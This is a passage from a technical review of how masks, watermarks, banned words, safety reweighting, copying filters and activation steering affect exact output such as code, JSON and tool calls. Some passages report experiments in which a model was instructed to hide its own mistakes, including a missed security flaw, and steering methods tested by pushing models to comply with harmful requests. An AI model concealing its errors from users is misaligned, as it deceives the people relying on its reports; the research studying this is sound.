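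*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. Across six open models, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing from the request, but a mask for XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59.4 points. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

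*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the mask. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, whereas enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that a mask lowered Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt accuracy from 92.5% to 35.0%, but that another model, which had failed completely without a mask, reached 75% with one.

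A result from Nguyen and colleagues helps to explain these differences. For any complete output $Y$ that the mask allows,

$$P_C(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y)$$

No $Z_t$ exceeds 1, so a mask never makes a valid output less likely. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the mask allows the correct answer. The inequality also holds for a whole output, including the reasoning. A mask can therefore lower a score only by removing outputs the scorer would have accepted, such as a correct answer in plain text or one with reasoning before the opening bracket.

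Strict scoring can make the mask look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside a Markdown code fence as a failure, and under that rule the mask raised Gemma2-9B's score on GSM8K from 0% to 86.7%. When the model reasoned freely and put only its answer in JSON, the mask, which also required the answer to be a whole number, raised the score from 82.9% to 86.7%. Such rules about content often helped more than rules about form. On the last-letter task, requiring exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%, while requiring JSON alone didn't change it.

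*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a loss of accuracy that masking alone should not cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar tool calls. Every call fitted the schema with or without a mask, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. All 104 incorrect calls in the masked run had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

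If the unmasked calls were already valid, a mask for the same schema should have removed almost nothing. The enforced grammar was probably narrower than the schema, for example by fixing the field order or spacing, or else the two runs differed in some other way. Either way, a dashboard that tracks only valid JSON would have shown 100% in both runs.

### How a mask turns visible errors into silent ones

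Without a mask, some errors stop the record from parsing, so the software can catch them and ask the model again. A mask removes that warning. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses strings of five binary digits to explain the problem. The grammar allows every string that starts with 1, but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000. The model assigns all 32 strings equal probability.

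| | 00000 | Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1/32 | 1/32 | 15/32 |
| Mask | 1/2 | 1/32 | 0 |
| Retry until valid | 1/17 | 1/17 | 0 |

If the model starts with 0, the mask forces four more zeros, so all the probability of the invalid strings moves to 00000. If the right answer is 10110, masking leaves its chance at 3.1%, while retrying until the output is valid raises it to 5.9%.

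Grammar-aligned decoding is designed to match the last row without the wasted attempts. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints, would produce a valid string. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance the expected future grammaticality. In this example, it is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the correct odds of 1 to 16.

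Computing the exact chance that the model will complete a partial output grammatically takes too much computation for a real grammar. ASAp estimates this chance by sampling repeatedly, which can take up to 20 times as long as plain masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) saves time by backtracking only part of the way after an error, most often to a recent token with high entropy. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model on 1,000 samples per grammar to predict the chance from the parser's state, and add its logarithm to the masked logits. Their full versions came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

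These methods correct only the distortion that the mask introduces. If most of the loss comes from asking the model to reason inside a format, it is better to let the model reason in plain text and fill in the record afterwards. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy. Filling in the record is then largely copying, so a watermark should not alter it.

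### Watermarks on records and tool calls

There are few direct tests of token watermarks on JSON. Lasso Security's tests of SynthID-Text on tool calls are an exception. Zhang and colleagues mention structured data as a reason for developing CATMARK, but they tested it on code, mathematics and programming questions.

The closest evidence on exact copying comes from Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*. They gave models a paragraph from Wikipedia and asked for facts in it, such as dates, numbers and identifiers. For each condition they compared 1,000 pairs of answers with and without a watermark. The table shows how many points of accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost under four of the six watermarks they tested, at a false positive rate of 1%:

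| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 90% detected, facts exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 2.4 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The green list damaged numbers and dates most. SWEET did slightly worse than the plain green list, which suggests that an entropy threshold loses its advantage when the text has little entropy and the watermark must still be easy to detect.

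The watermarks in the 90% column are very strong. Unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, or about half a bit per token, and the green list raised it to 12.98. The losses for Gumbel-max and SynthID are harder to explain, because neither should add errors on average over keys. Plain Gumbel-max also has no strength setting. If the experimenters reached the higher detection rates by raising the temperature, that alone could have caused the extra errors.

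The last column shows the effect of exempting facts. Ye and colleagues' software finds names, dates, numbers and identifiers in the supplied text and leaves the logits of their tokens unbiased. Their formula exempts only those tokens, so a wrong number that isn't in the text could still receive a positive bias. Switching the bias off for the whole step would be safer.

Some errors remain even then, because earlier watermarked words change what the model writes next. Ye and colleagues found that models' attention to the relevant facts fell as a watermarked answer got longer. Past about 70 tokens, this drift caused more of the errors than the watermark's bias on the words stating the fact. This is a reason to keep structured records short, or to leave the text before the values unwatermarked.

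Another approach marks an agent's actions rather than its tokens. An agent may have two suitable tools even when each tool's arguments have only one correct form. *AgentMark* (2026) uses a secret key to sample the next action while preserving the model's probabilities. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) instead adds a bias towards certain actions.

*LoRo-Mark* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that AgentMark and another action watermark both lowered performance on 300 tasks in three domains. Its method protects normal work by activating the watermark only when it detects a forensic request, but this verifies the agent rather than the records the agent has already written.

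### Banned words

A ban is a mask that someone writes by hand. Banning the token `kill` might make sense for a children's chatbot, but Python's function for stopping another process is `os.kill`. If the model gives `kill` a probability of 0.98 after `os.`, the ban makes it sample from the tokens that shared the remaining 2%. One candidate is `_exit`, which would still parse but would stop the program itself instead of the other process.

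If the tokenizer splits a longer banned word into several pieces, banning any one piece outright also blocks every other word that contains it. The ban should therefore forbid the last piece only when the earlier ones precede it. Even then, the model has already written the start of the word and must finish it some other way, which in code can produce a name that doesn't exist.

A ban can also conflict with a grammar mask. If a field accepts only `true` or `false` and a ban covers `true`, every record will contain `false`. If the ban covers both, no token is left and generation visibly fails.

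Nguyen and colleagues tested a mild version of this conflict on film reviews. The prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the models could write only one of ten alternatives, such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4% for Qwen3-4B and by 5.6 to 8.8 points for three other models. The researchers consider this promising for content filtering, since the models usually kept the right meaning, but a program that accepts only "Positive" or "Negative" would reject all of these answers.

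### Reweighting towards safer text

Some safety methods use other models to decide which tokens to favour. DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues published in 2021, uses an expert trained on harmless text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text:

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

The three $z$ terms are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. In the original tests of GPT-2 on open-ended prose, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to about 13%, while perplexity rose from about 25 to 32.

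DExperts does not change a forced token's probability if the expert and the anti-expert give the token the same lead over its rivals. They may not do so on code, because their training texts differ in more than toxicity. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.999, a lead of 6.9 in logits over its only rival, and the expert gives it a lead 2 logits smaller than the anti-expert does. At α = 2, the right token's lead shrinks to 2.9 and its probability falls to 0.95.

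SafeDecoding, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), limits the damage by acting only on the first few tokens, two by default. That is often enough to start a refusal, and the model then continues normally. For each candidate token, SafeDecoding combines the main model's probability $p$ with the probability $p'$ from a version trained to refuse harmful requests:

$$\tilde p = p + \alpha\,(p' - p)$$

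Reported scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by about 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2. Both models are now old, and one wrong character would barely affect the score on such a test.

A bare JSON record has to start with a bracket, whereas the opening words of a long answer rarely have to be exact. If the main model gives the bracket a probability of 0.95 and the safety-trained version gives it 0.93, SafeDecoding with α = 3 lowers it to 0.89. A grammar mask would restore the bracket, but it would also prevent a refusal, since "I can't help with that" isn't valid JSON. A schema for a sensitive task therefore needs a field in which the model can refuse.

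### Filters against copying

Watermarks usually leave a memorised passage intact because the model is nearly certain of every word. A copying filter acts on exactly those words.

MemFree decoding, which Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues described in 2022, stores every run of *n* tokens from the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact index. Before the model writes a token, MemFree looks up the run that the token would complete. If the run is in the index, MemFree forbids the token and the model picks another.

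Suppose *n* = 10 and each word is one token. The Gettysburg Address begins "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought forth", and the filter forbids "forth" because it is the tenth word. The model can then copy nine more words before the next forced change, so a recital of the full address, about 270 words, would contain at least 27 errors. With *n* = 50 it would contain at least five, and the filter would not alter quotations of fewer than 50 words.

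A Bloom filter never misses a stored run, but it sometimes reports a run it does not contain. If that happens in 1% of lookups, a completely original text of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one wrong block. Reducing the rate to 0.01% lowers this chance to 1% but requires a larger index.

Code also contains many runs that nobody needs to protect, such as common import lines and standard open-source licence text. Changing a word in an import line breaks the program, and changing one in a licence may alter its legal meaning. Ippolito and colleagues showed that a model can still reproduce a passage with small changes that the filter doesn't catch, so the filter spoils exact quotations more reliably than it prevents recognisable copies.

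GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that withholds, rather than alters, suggestions that match public code on GitHub. It checks each suggestion together with the code around it, about 150 characters in all. GitHub has estimated that about 1% of suggestions contain a match of that length. Withholding is safer when output must be exact, because the programmer gets no code instead of broken code. If users allow matches, Copilot can show where the code appears and under what licence.

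Google's Gemini API can stop a response and give "RECITATION" as the reason. If this happens halfway through a JSON record, the record is incomplete. Google advises making the prompt more distinctive and raising the temperature, which makes an exact quotation less likely.

BloomScrub, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), runs after the model has finished writing. It searches the text for long verbatim matches, has a model rewrite them, and repeats the search. If a long match remains, BloomScrub can withhold the answer. Rewriting works well for a summary with too much copied text, but it turns a quotation into a paraphrase, which is a misquotation if the quotation marks stay in place.

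CP-Fuse, from Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), combines two models trained on separate collections and gives more weight to the one that assigned the text so far a lower probability. It needs no index of protected text. This weighting makes a passage that only one model has memorised hard to reproduce. A famous speech that appears in both collections should still be reproducible, because both models predict the same next word.

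### Quotations that a filter should allow

A rule based on match length treats a pirated novel, a speech from 1863, a licensed news article and a contract the user has just pasted into the prompt the same way, regardless of whether copying is permitted. Published figures on how often filters block legitimate text are hard to find, so a team has to measure this itself by requesting passages of each kind with the filter on and off and checking whether the output matches the source exactly.

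One remedy is to index only protected works, but these can contain public-domain text. For example, a recent biography of Lincoln may quote the whole Gettysburg Address, and indexing the biography would then block the speech unless the developer also removes every run of text that occurs in a public-domain source. Licensed text needs similar treatment, and the developer has to update the index when a licence expires.

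Text in the user's prompt is easier to exempt. The filter can allow any run of tokens that appears there, which lets the model quote a contract, correct a document or return a file with one line changed. This reveals no protected text that the user doesn't already have. The exemption should cover only runs that lie entirely within the prompt. Otherwise, a user could paste the first page of a novel and have the model reproduce the second.

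## Activation steering on tasks with one right answer

Activation steering changes the model's internal state, usually at every token, for example to make the model more honest or more likely to refuse. Unlike a ban or a copying filter, it isn't limited to a list of tokens, so it also acts on brackets, digits and quoted words.

### How steering shifts a near-certain choice

To find a steering direction, developers usually collect pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question. They record the model's activations at one layer for each example, then subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. During generation, the software adds a multiple of this direction, $v$, to the activations $h$ at layer $\ell$:

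$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the behaviour instead.

The effect on the next token is simplest at the last layer. There the model computes the logit of token $k$ by multiplying the activations by a fixed list of weights, $u_k$, and adding up the products. Leaving aside a normalisation step, steering changes the lead of token A over token B by

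$$\alpha\,(u_A - u_B)\cdot v$$

Steering at the last layer therefore amounts to a fixed logit bias on every token in the vocabulary. Whether it causes an error depends on how this push compares with the right token's lead. A token with probability 0.999 leads a single rival by about 6.9 logits:

| Push towards the wrong token, in logits | Errors, plain sampling | Errors, top-p of 0.9 | Errors, greedy decoding |
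|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 29% | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | 75% | 75% | 100% |

With greedy decoding, a push of 6.8 has no effect, but a push of 7 makes the model wrong every time. With top-p at 0.9, errors start abruptly at a push of about 4.7. A team that tests only one strength may see perfect output, then break many programs by turning the steering up slightly.

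Plain sampling has no such safe range. In the earlier example of 100 near-certain tokens, if steering pushes by 2 logits at each one, towards the wrong token at half of them and away from it at the rest, the chance of a flawless program falls from 90% to 69%. With top-p at 0.9, the program would be flawless every time, with or without steering.

Errors from steering also tend to repeat, because the steering direction stays the same, while a green-list watermark favours different tokens as the context changes. In this simple picture, a direction that favours `<=` over `<` does so at every comparison in the program.

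### What the later layers do to the push

Developers usually add the steering vector near the middle of the network, and the remaining layers transform it before it reaches the logits. Its effect on the logits depends on the text so far, so the same vector could favour `<=` on one line and `<` on another.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how steering one behaviour would change others. Their simpler forecast compared the steering direction with the activations that signal each of the other behaviours a few layers later. A better forecast first estimated how the layers in between would change the steering direction. For held-out steered behaviours, this raised the rank correlation with the measured effects from 0.25–0.34 to 0.35–0.39, depending on the model. Repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.91, so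 even the better forecast failed to predict much of steering's effect on other behaviours.

Strong steering can also shift probability to outputs it doesn't favour. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers, one with the desired trait and one with its opposite. At low steering strengths, the log-odds between the two answers changed linearly, as the margin argument predicts. At higher strengths, the curve bent and then flattened. The total probability of the two answers was highest near zero steering and fell in both directions. They attribute this fall to activations leaving the region that the later layers learned to handle in training. In code, a forced token could therefore lose probability to many unlikely tokens at once, even if the steering direction favours none of them in particular.

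Steering earlier tokens also affects later ones, because later layers read the altered activations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own mistakes, such as a security flaw it had missed in a code review, and it scored 24 out of 100 for honesty. Adding an honesty direction to both the prompt and the answer raised the score to 75, while adding it only to the answer raised it to 38. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing how the model processed the prompt. In a copying task the prompt contains the text to copy, so steering might also interfere with how the model processes that text, though this experiment did not test copying.

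### Side effects on other behaviours and abilities

Steering rarely changes only the intended behaviour. Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model scored the answers on 67 behaviours, including refusal, thoroughness and concision. On average, steering one behaviour had significant side effects on about 22 to 33 of the 67 (33% to 50%).

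The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The team had limited steering strength to a range in which the text did not degenerate, so these effects can occur in answers that show no obvious damage.

On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variation. This could matter for structured data, because a wordier model may add a sentence before a JSON record. A program that expects only JSON would then reject the output, even if the record itself was correct.

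Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set explicit limits on the loss of ability. He steered seven behaviours in both directions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of the 56 combinations, he chose the most effective strength that appeared to cost no more than 1, 3 or 5 points on any of three multiple-choice tests. He then checked the chosen settings on fresh questions:

| Allowed loss | Combinations with any steering | Held up on fresh data |
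|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering changed behaviour more reliably than it preserved ability. At the 1-point limit, the change in behaviour persisted in 23 of the 24 steered combinations, but only 9 stayed within the limit on ability. Some of those failures may be statistical, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. If steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the interval still reaches about 1.1 points below zero, so the setting would fail despite causing no net loss.

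The limits held only on the tests used to set them. At the settings chosen for a 3-point loss, accuracy on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number, fell by an average of 10.24 points. This estimate is rough because it rests on 64 questions, each worth about 1.6 points, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. It still suggests that steering harms a model's ability to write out a solution more than its ability to choose an option.

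Two more problems appeared in longer answers. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens and would have been a failed record in a data pipeline. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, and Raj removed them before scoring quality.

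Prompting is often a better way to get the same behaviour. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Most methods steered activations, and the others were prompting and fine-tuning baselines. The paper measured how strongly each method made answers express each of 500 concepts, and used eleven other measures to track side effects on language quality, ability and safety. No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than a generated prompt without causing more side effects overall. On the larger model, one of the stronger methods raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a two-point scale but worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range.

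Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of a million random weightings of the measures, but in only 89% to 92% of those that put most of the weight on a few measures. A team that cares only about exact output would also weight a few measures heavily, and Yang and colleagues found that some steering methods preserved certain abilities better than prompting did. The concepts they studied also differ from safety behaviours such as honesty, for which the results might be different.

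### Steering only when the behaviour calls for it

Conditional activation steering checks the input and steers only if it meets a condition. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) lists it among methods that induce refusal only for malicious prompts. A coding request that the check doesn't flag gets the same output as it would from the unsteered model. The damage depends on how often the check wrongly flags harmless requests, such as a question about killing a Python process. If it wrongly flags 2% of coding requests and steering breaks 30% of the resulting programs, 0.6% of all programs break.

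Herbster and colleagues make the decision at each token instead. They train a simple classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations, which gives a boundary $m$ along the steering direction. Each token's activations have a position ρ along the same direction. If ρ is at or above the boundary, the token stays as it is. Below it, their two methods move the activations by different amounts:

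| Method | Shift along the steering direction |
|---|---|
| Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) | $s - \rho$, which always ends at the target $s$ |
| Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) | $2\alpha(m-\rho)$, which grows with the distance from the boundary |

Both methods made the model more honest, but they had very different effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with honesty measured under the dishonest prompt:

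| Method | Honesty score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% |
| Fixed addition | 75 | about 69% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% |

StTP lost 16 points on MMLU because neutral text often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary in this model. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 10, and a neutral token is at −0.1. StTP moves the token by 10.1, while StMP, at the strength of 4 used here, moves it by only 0.8. For a strongly dishonest token at −2, StTP's shift is 12 and StMP's is 16, so StMP makes the smaller change only near the boundary.

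On Qwen3.6-27B, StTP's honesty steering changed MMLU by no more than about 0.6 points. That supports the explanation and means a team has to check where ordinary text falls in its own model. StMP's smaller loss on Llama came with less honesty, so part of its advantage may reflect weaker steering.

Fixed addition particularly harmed long answers. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion at high strengths, the average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. In ten-turn conversations at a lower strength, the share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%. StMP showed no such growth in either test. These were emotional conversations, but unwanted length or repetition would also spoil a file in a fixed format.

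### COAST's search for the least disruptive change

COAST, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, steers every token but looks for the change that disturbs other features least. It scales the activations $h$ and the steering direction $d$ to length 1, then finds new activations $x$ that solve

$$\min_x\;(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x\|=1,\;\; d^\top x = a$$

The number $a$ is the required alignment with the steering direction. The matrix Σ comes from activations on a sample of ordinary text, and it makes a change more costly in directions that the model uses heavily. The search has three steps:

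1. Rotate the activations towards the steering direction until they reach the required alignment.
2. Keep the length and alignment fixed, and move step by step to points with a lower cost.
3. Restore the original length.

For example, one solution might move the activations by 0.5 in a direction with a weight of 10, and another by 0.8 in a direction with a weight of 1. Their weighted squared distances are 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 and 0.8² × 1 = 0.64, so COAST would use the longer move.

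The tests steered four models towards complying with harmful requests and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same compliance rate, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than adding a fixed direction. But plain rotation, which is COAST's first step alone, did almost as well: averaged over steering strengths, its accuracy was within 0.33 points of COAST's on every model. Most of the gain over addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activations' length rather than from the search.

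COAST beat rotation on GSM8K for all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. The researchers also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between the cost and accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because stronger steering both raises the cost and lowers accuracy.

The choice of text for Σ could matter for code, because a direction that helps the model match brackets may carry little weight if the sample is mostly prose. Nguyen and colleagues say the sample can come from the target task, so a team could use its own code, but their benchmarks don't show whether that would reduce programming errors.

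### How little of this evidence concerns exact output

Most of these experiments asked a model to choose an option or had another model judge its prose:

| Study | Multiple choice | Short exact answer | Format check | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | MMLU | – | – | Conversation and instruction following |
| Raj | Three protected tests | GSM8K | – | Open-ended answers |
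| Yang and colleagues | MMLU and others | MATH | IFEval | Fluency and relevance |
| Ong and colleagues | – | – | – | 67 behaviours, partly on coding prompts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five short tests | GSM8K | – | Compliance with harmful requests |

IFEval comes closest to a test of structured output, because it uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions about its form. MATH and GSM8K require the right final answer, but the model can word its reasoning in many ways. None of the results above come from running generated programs, comparing long quotations with their source or checking records against a schema.

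A judge scoring code for thoroughness or concision can miss bugs in it. For example, one coding prompt in the 67-behaviour experiment asks the model to fix a function that should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The answer `sorted(set(nums))[-2]` handles duplicates but still crashes if the list has only one distinct number.

A good multiple-choice score is weak evidence that long output will be correct. An error on one token in a thousand would lower the score on one-token answers by only about a tenth of a point, but it would leave a mistake in most 1,000-token files. A poor score can also overstate the risk to code, because a knowledge question may involve a close choice that a small push can reverse, while the correct tokens in a simple program have much larger leads over the alternatives. So neither the 16-point loss on MMLU nor StMP's smaller loss shows whether the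 steering that caused it would break code.

### Why an entropy threshold would behave differently

Conditional steering and the honesty boundary depend on whether a behaviour seems to be present. An entropy threshold, which some watermarks use to skip near-certain tokens, depends on whether the token is free to change. The two rules can give opposite results:

| What the model is about to write | Honesty boundary | Entropy threshold |
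|---|---|---|
| A forced bracket whose activations fall below the boundary | Steers | Leaves alone |
| A false "No" that the model is almost certain to write | Steers | Leaves alone |
| A free choice of variable name in an honest answer | Leaves alone | Steers |

An entropy threshold would keep steering from changing the bracket, but it would also keep steering from correcting a confident lie. A watermark can skip near-certain tokens and lose almost no evidence, whereas correcting such lies is the main purpose of honesty steering. Steering only when both conditions are met would leave more code unchanged but still miss the lie.

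Another problem is that the model's entropy is available only after the last layer, when the steering layer has already run. With Llama-3.3-70B steered at layer 26 of 80, the software could finish an unsteered pass, check the entropy and repeat the later layers with steering if the model was uncertain. In code, it would need to repeat them for only a minority of tokens.

Even then, the probabilities at a skipped token could differ from the unsteered model's, because the later layers would still use the altered activations of earlier tokens. To recover the original probabilities for the text so far, the software would have to keep a second, unsteered set of stored activations and update it at every token.

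## Deciding where to apply a measure

After testing, a team knows roughly how much a watermark, ban or steering method degrades each kind of output, but it still has to decide which outputs the measure should cover. One answer from a coding assistant may contain an explanation, a program and a tool call, and the best choice can differ for each.

### Five questions

A team can work through these questions in order and stop as soon as one of them settles the matter:

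1. What harm does the measure prevent on this task?
2. How much of that protection remains at the task's entropy?
3. How much did the measure lower the task's score in testing?
4. Who bears the loss?
5. Could something else do the job without changing any tokens?

Suppose a reporting tool has a model write SQL queries and sends them straight to a database. No person reads the queries or could mistake them for human writing, so a watermark would prevent little harm. The team can leave them unmarked without testing anything. A coding agent that hides a security flaw, however, could do far more harm than one that fails a few more tests, so a team might accept a greater loss from steering the agent towards honesty than from a watermark.

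Low entropy reduces protection in two ways. The detector misses more marked texts, and each text it does flag is more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 texts, 200 of them marked, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Prose, 80% detected | Code, 20% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts found | 160 | 40 |
| Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 5% | 17% |

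Editing has the same effect. Rijo reports that detection of OpenAI's watermark fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

A watermark can damage any output it marks, but it is useful only for the outputs that someone later checks. If a service writes 100,000 programs a day and its watermark breaks 0.5% of them, it breaks 500. If someone eventually checks one program in 1,000 and the detector recognises 20% of those, the service identifies 20 programs and breaks 25 for each one identified. Doubling the detection rate would only halve that ratio. A distortion-free watermark should bring the added failures close to zero, on average over keys, so for code the choice of design matters more than signal strength.

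A measure often harms some people and benefits others. A watermark can break a programmer's code while letting a teacher or an online platform check where the code came from. A company that bears both the harm and the benefit can weigh them itself. Otherwise, the provider should at least tell users how the measure degrades their output.

### Alternatives that leave the tokens alone

Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note attached to a file, recording which company's model made it. It doesn't depend on the text's entropy, so it works as well for a three-line program as for a novel. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide to the company's checking tool, warns that editing, converting or sharing a file can remove the metadata. Code copied out of a chat window doesn't carry the metadata at all. A coding tool could instead add a signed record to each commit, the unit in which programmers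 save changes to a project.

With logging, the provider could store a hash of every run of 50 tokens the model writes, then hash a suspect text the same way and look for matches. Logging doesn't change the output, but the provider has to keep data on everything its users generate, and changing one token alters up to 50 of the hashes. The check can also match a program that somebody else wrote independently, because code that leaves the writer no choice looks the same whoever writes it.

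Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, considers a detection method that needs neither a watermark nor a log. The provider would run a text through its models and check how closely their predictions match it. He rejects this method because too much human writing would match and because checking every text against every model would be prohibitively expensive. False matches would probably be even more common with code.

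Checking output after generation suits harms such as copied or insecure code, but not uncertainty about whether a model wrote the text. A copying filter or security scanner can examine the finished program and withhold it if necessary. But the user has to wait for the check, and it leaves no mark in the text for a later reader to detect.

### A small loss over a long run

Agents make small losses expensive because they act many times in a row. If a measure adds a 0.5% chance of failure to each tool call and the agent can't recover from a failed call, the share of otherwise successful 50-call runs that it ruins is

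$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

The result depends heavily on the length of the run and on how many failures the agent repairs:

| Calls in the run | Runs ruined, no recovery | Runs ruined, 90% of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 9.5% |

An agent can repair only the errors it notices. A tool call that books a 180-minute meeting instead of a 30-minute one runs normally, so nothing prompts a second attempt. Even when the agent notices an error and tries again, a watermark that makes the model repeat its answers can lead to the same error.

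A half-point loss is also easy to miss in testing. If 1% of calls fail without the measure, a team needs about 7,700 independent calls per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. The team could instead compare whole runs. If each run makes 50 calls and cannot recover from a failed call, the share of successful runs would fall from about 60% to 47%, and 210 runs per arm would be enough to detect the drop. This takes more computation, about 10,500 calls per arm, but it measures the loss that users experience.

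For many tool calls, the first question is enough to decide. Only software reads these calls, so the measure provides little protection to justify the damage to the output.

### What EU law requires

Much of the pressure to watermark text comes from Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers until 2 December for systems already on the market (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

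The marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is "technically feasible". In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explained that feasibility is objective. A small company therefore cannot use its own lack of expertise as an excuse, but no provider has to use a method that doesn't exist yet. Costs and the limits of each type of content also count.

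The guidelines take most exact output out of the law's scope:

| Output | Does it need a mark? |
|---|---|
| Source code, SQL, YAML and JSON configuration | No, and comments that form an integral part of the code may be exempt too |
| Single words, captions and other short strings | No |
| Output that merely reproduces existing content | No |
| An agent's reasoning steps and web requests | No |
| Messages between machines that no person sees | No |
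| Grammar correction, light polishing and translation | No, under the exceptions for editing and minor changes |
| Summaries, and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |

The Commission reasons that the law protects people from deception, and that text only a compiler or a database will process is unlikely to deceive anyone. The law therefore doesn't require watermarks on the kinds of output they damage most.

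Mixed output is harder to classify. A JSON record may hold a product description that customers will read in an online shop. A README file, which explains a program to its users, is usually written in Markdown, a markup language. The guidelines count markup languages as source code only if a computer is meant to interpret the text, and a README is mainly for people. A company may qualify for a separate business exemption if its output is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals may see it, and the company does not intend to share it outside.

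The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code written by independent experts, gives providers a practical way to comply. For companies that sign it, enforcement will focus on whether they follow it. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190.

The experts' first draft of the Code, published by the European Commission (2025), left open how to mark software code and very short texts, whose quality would suffer from marking. The final Code, published on 10 June 2026, requires a watermark only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). One layer of marking is enough for such text, because it cannot carry metadata. Logging is optional, and PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, notes that logging alone doesn't satisfy Article 50.

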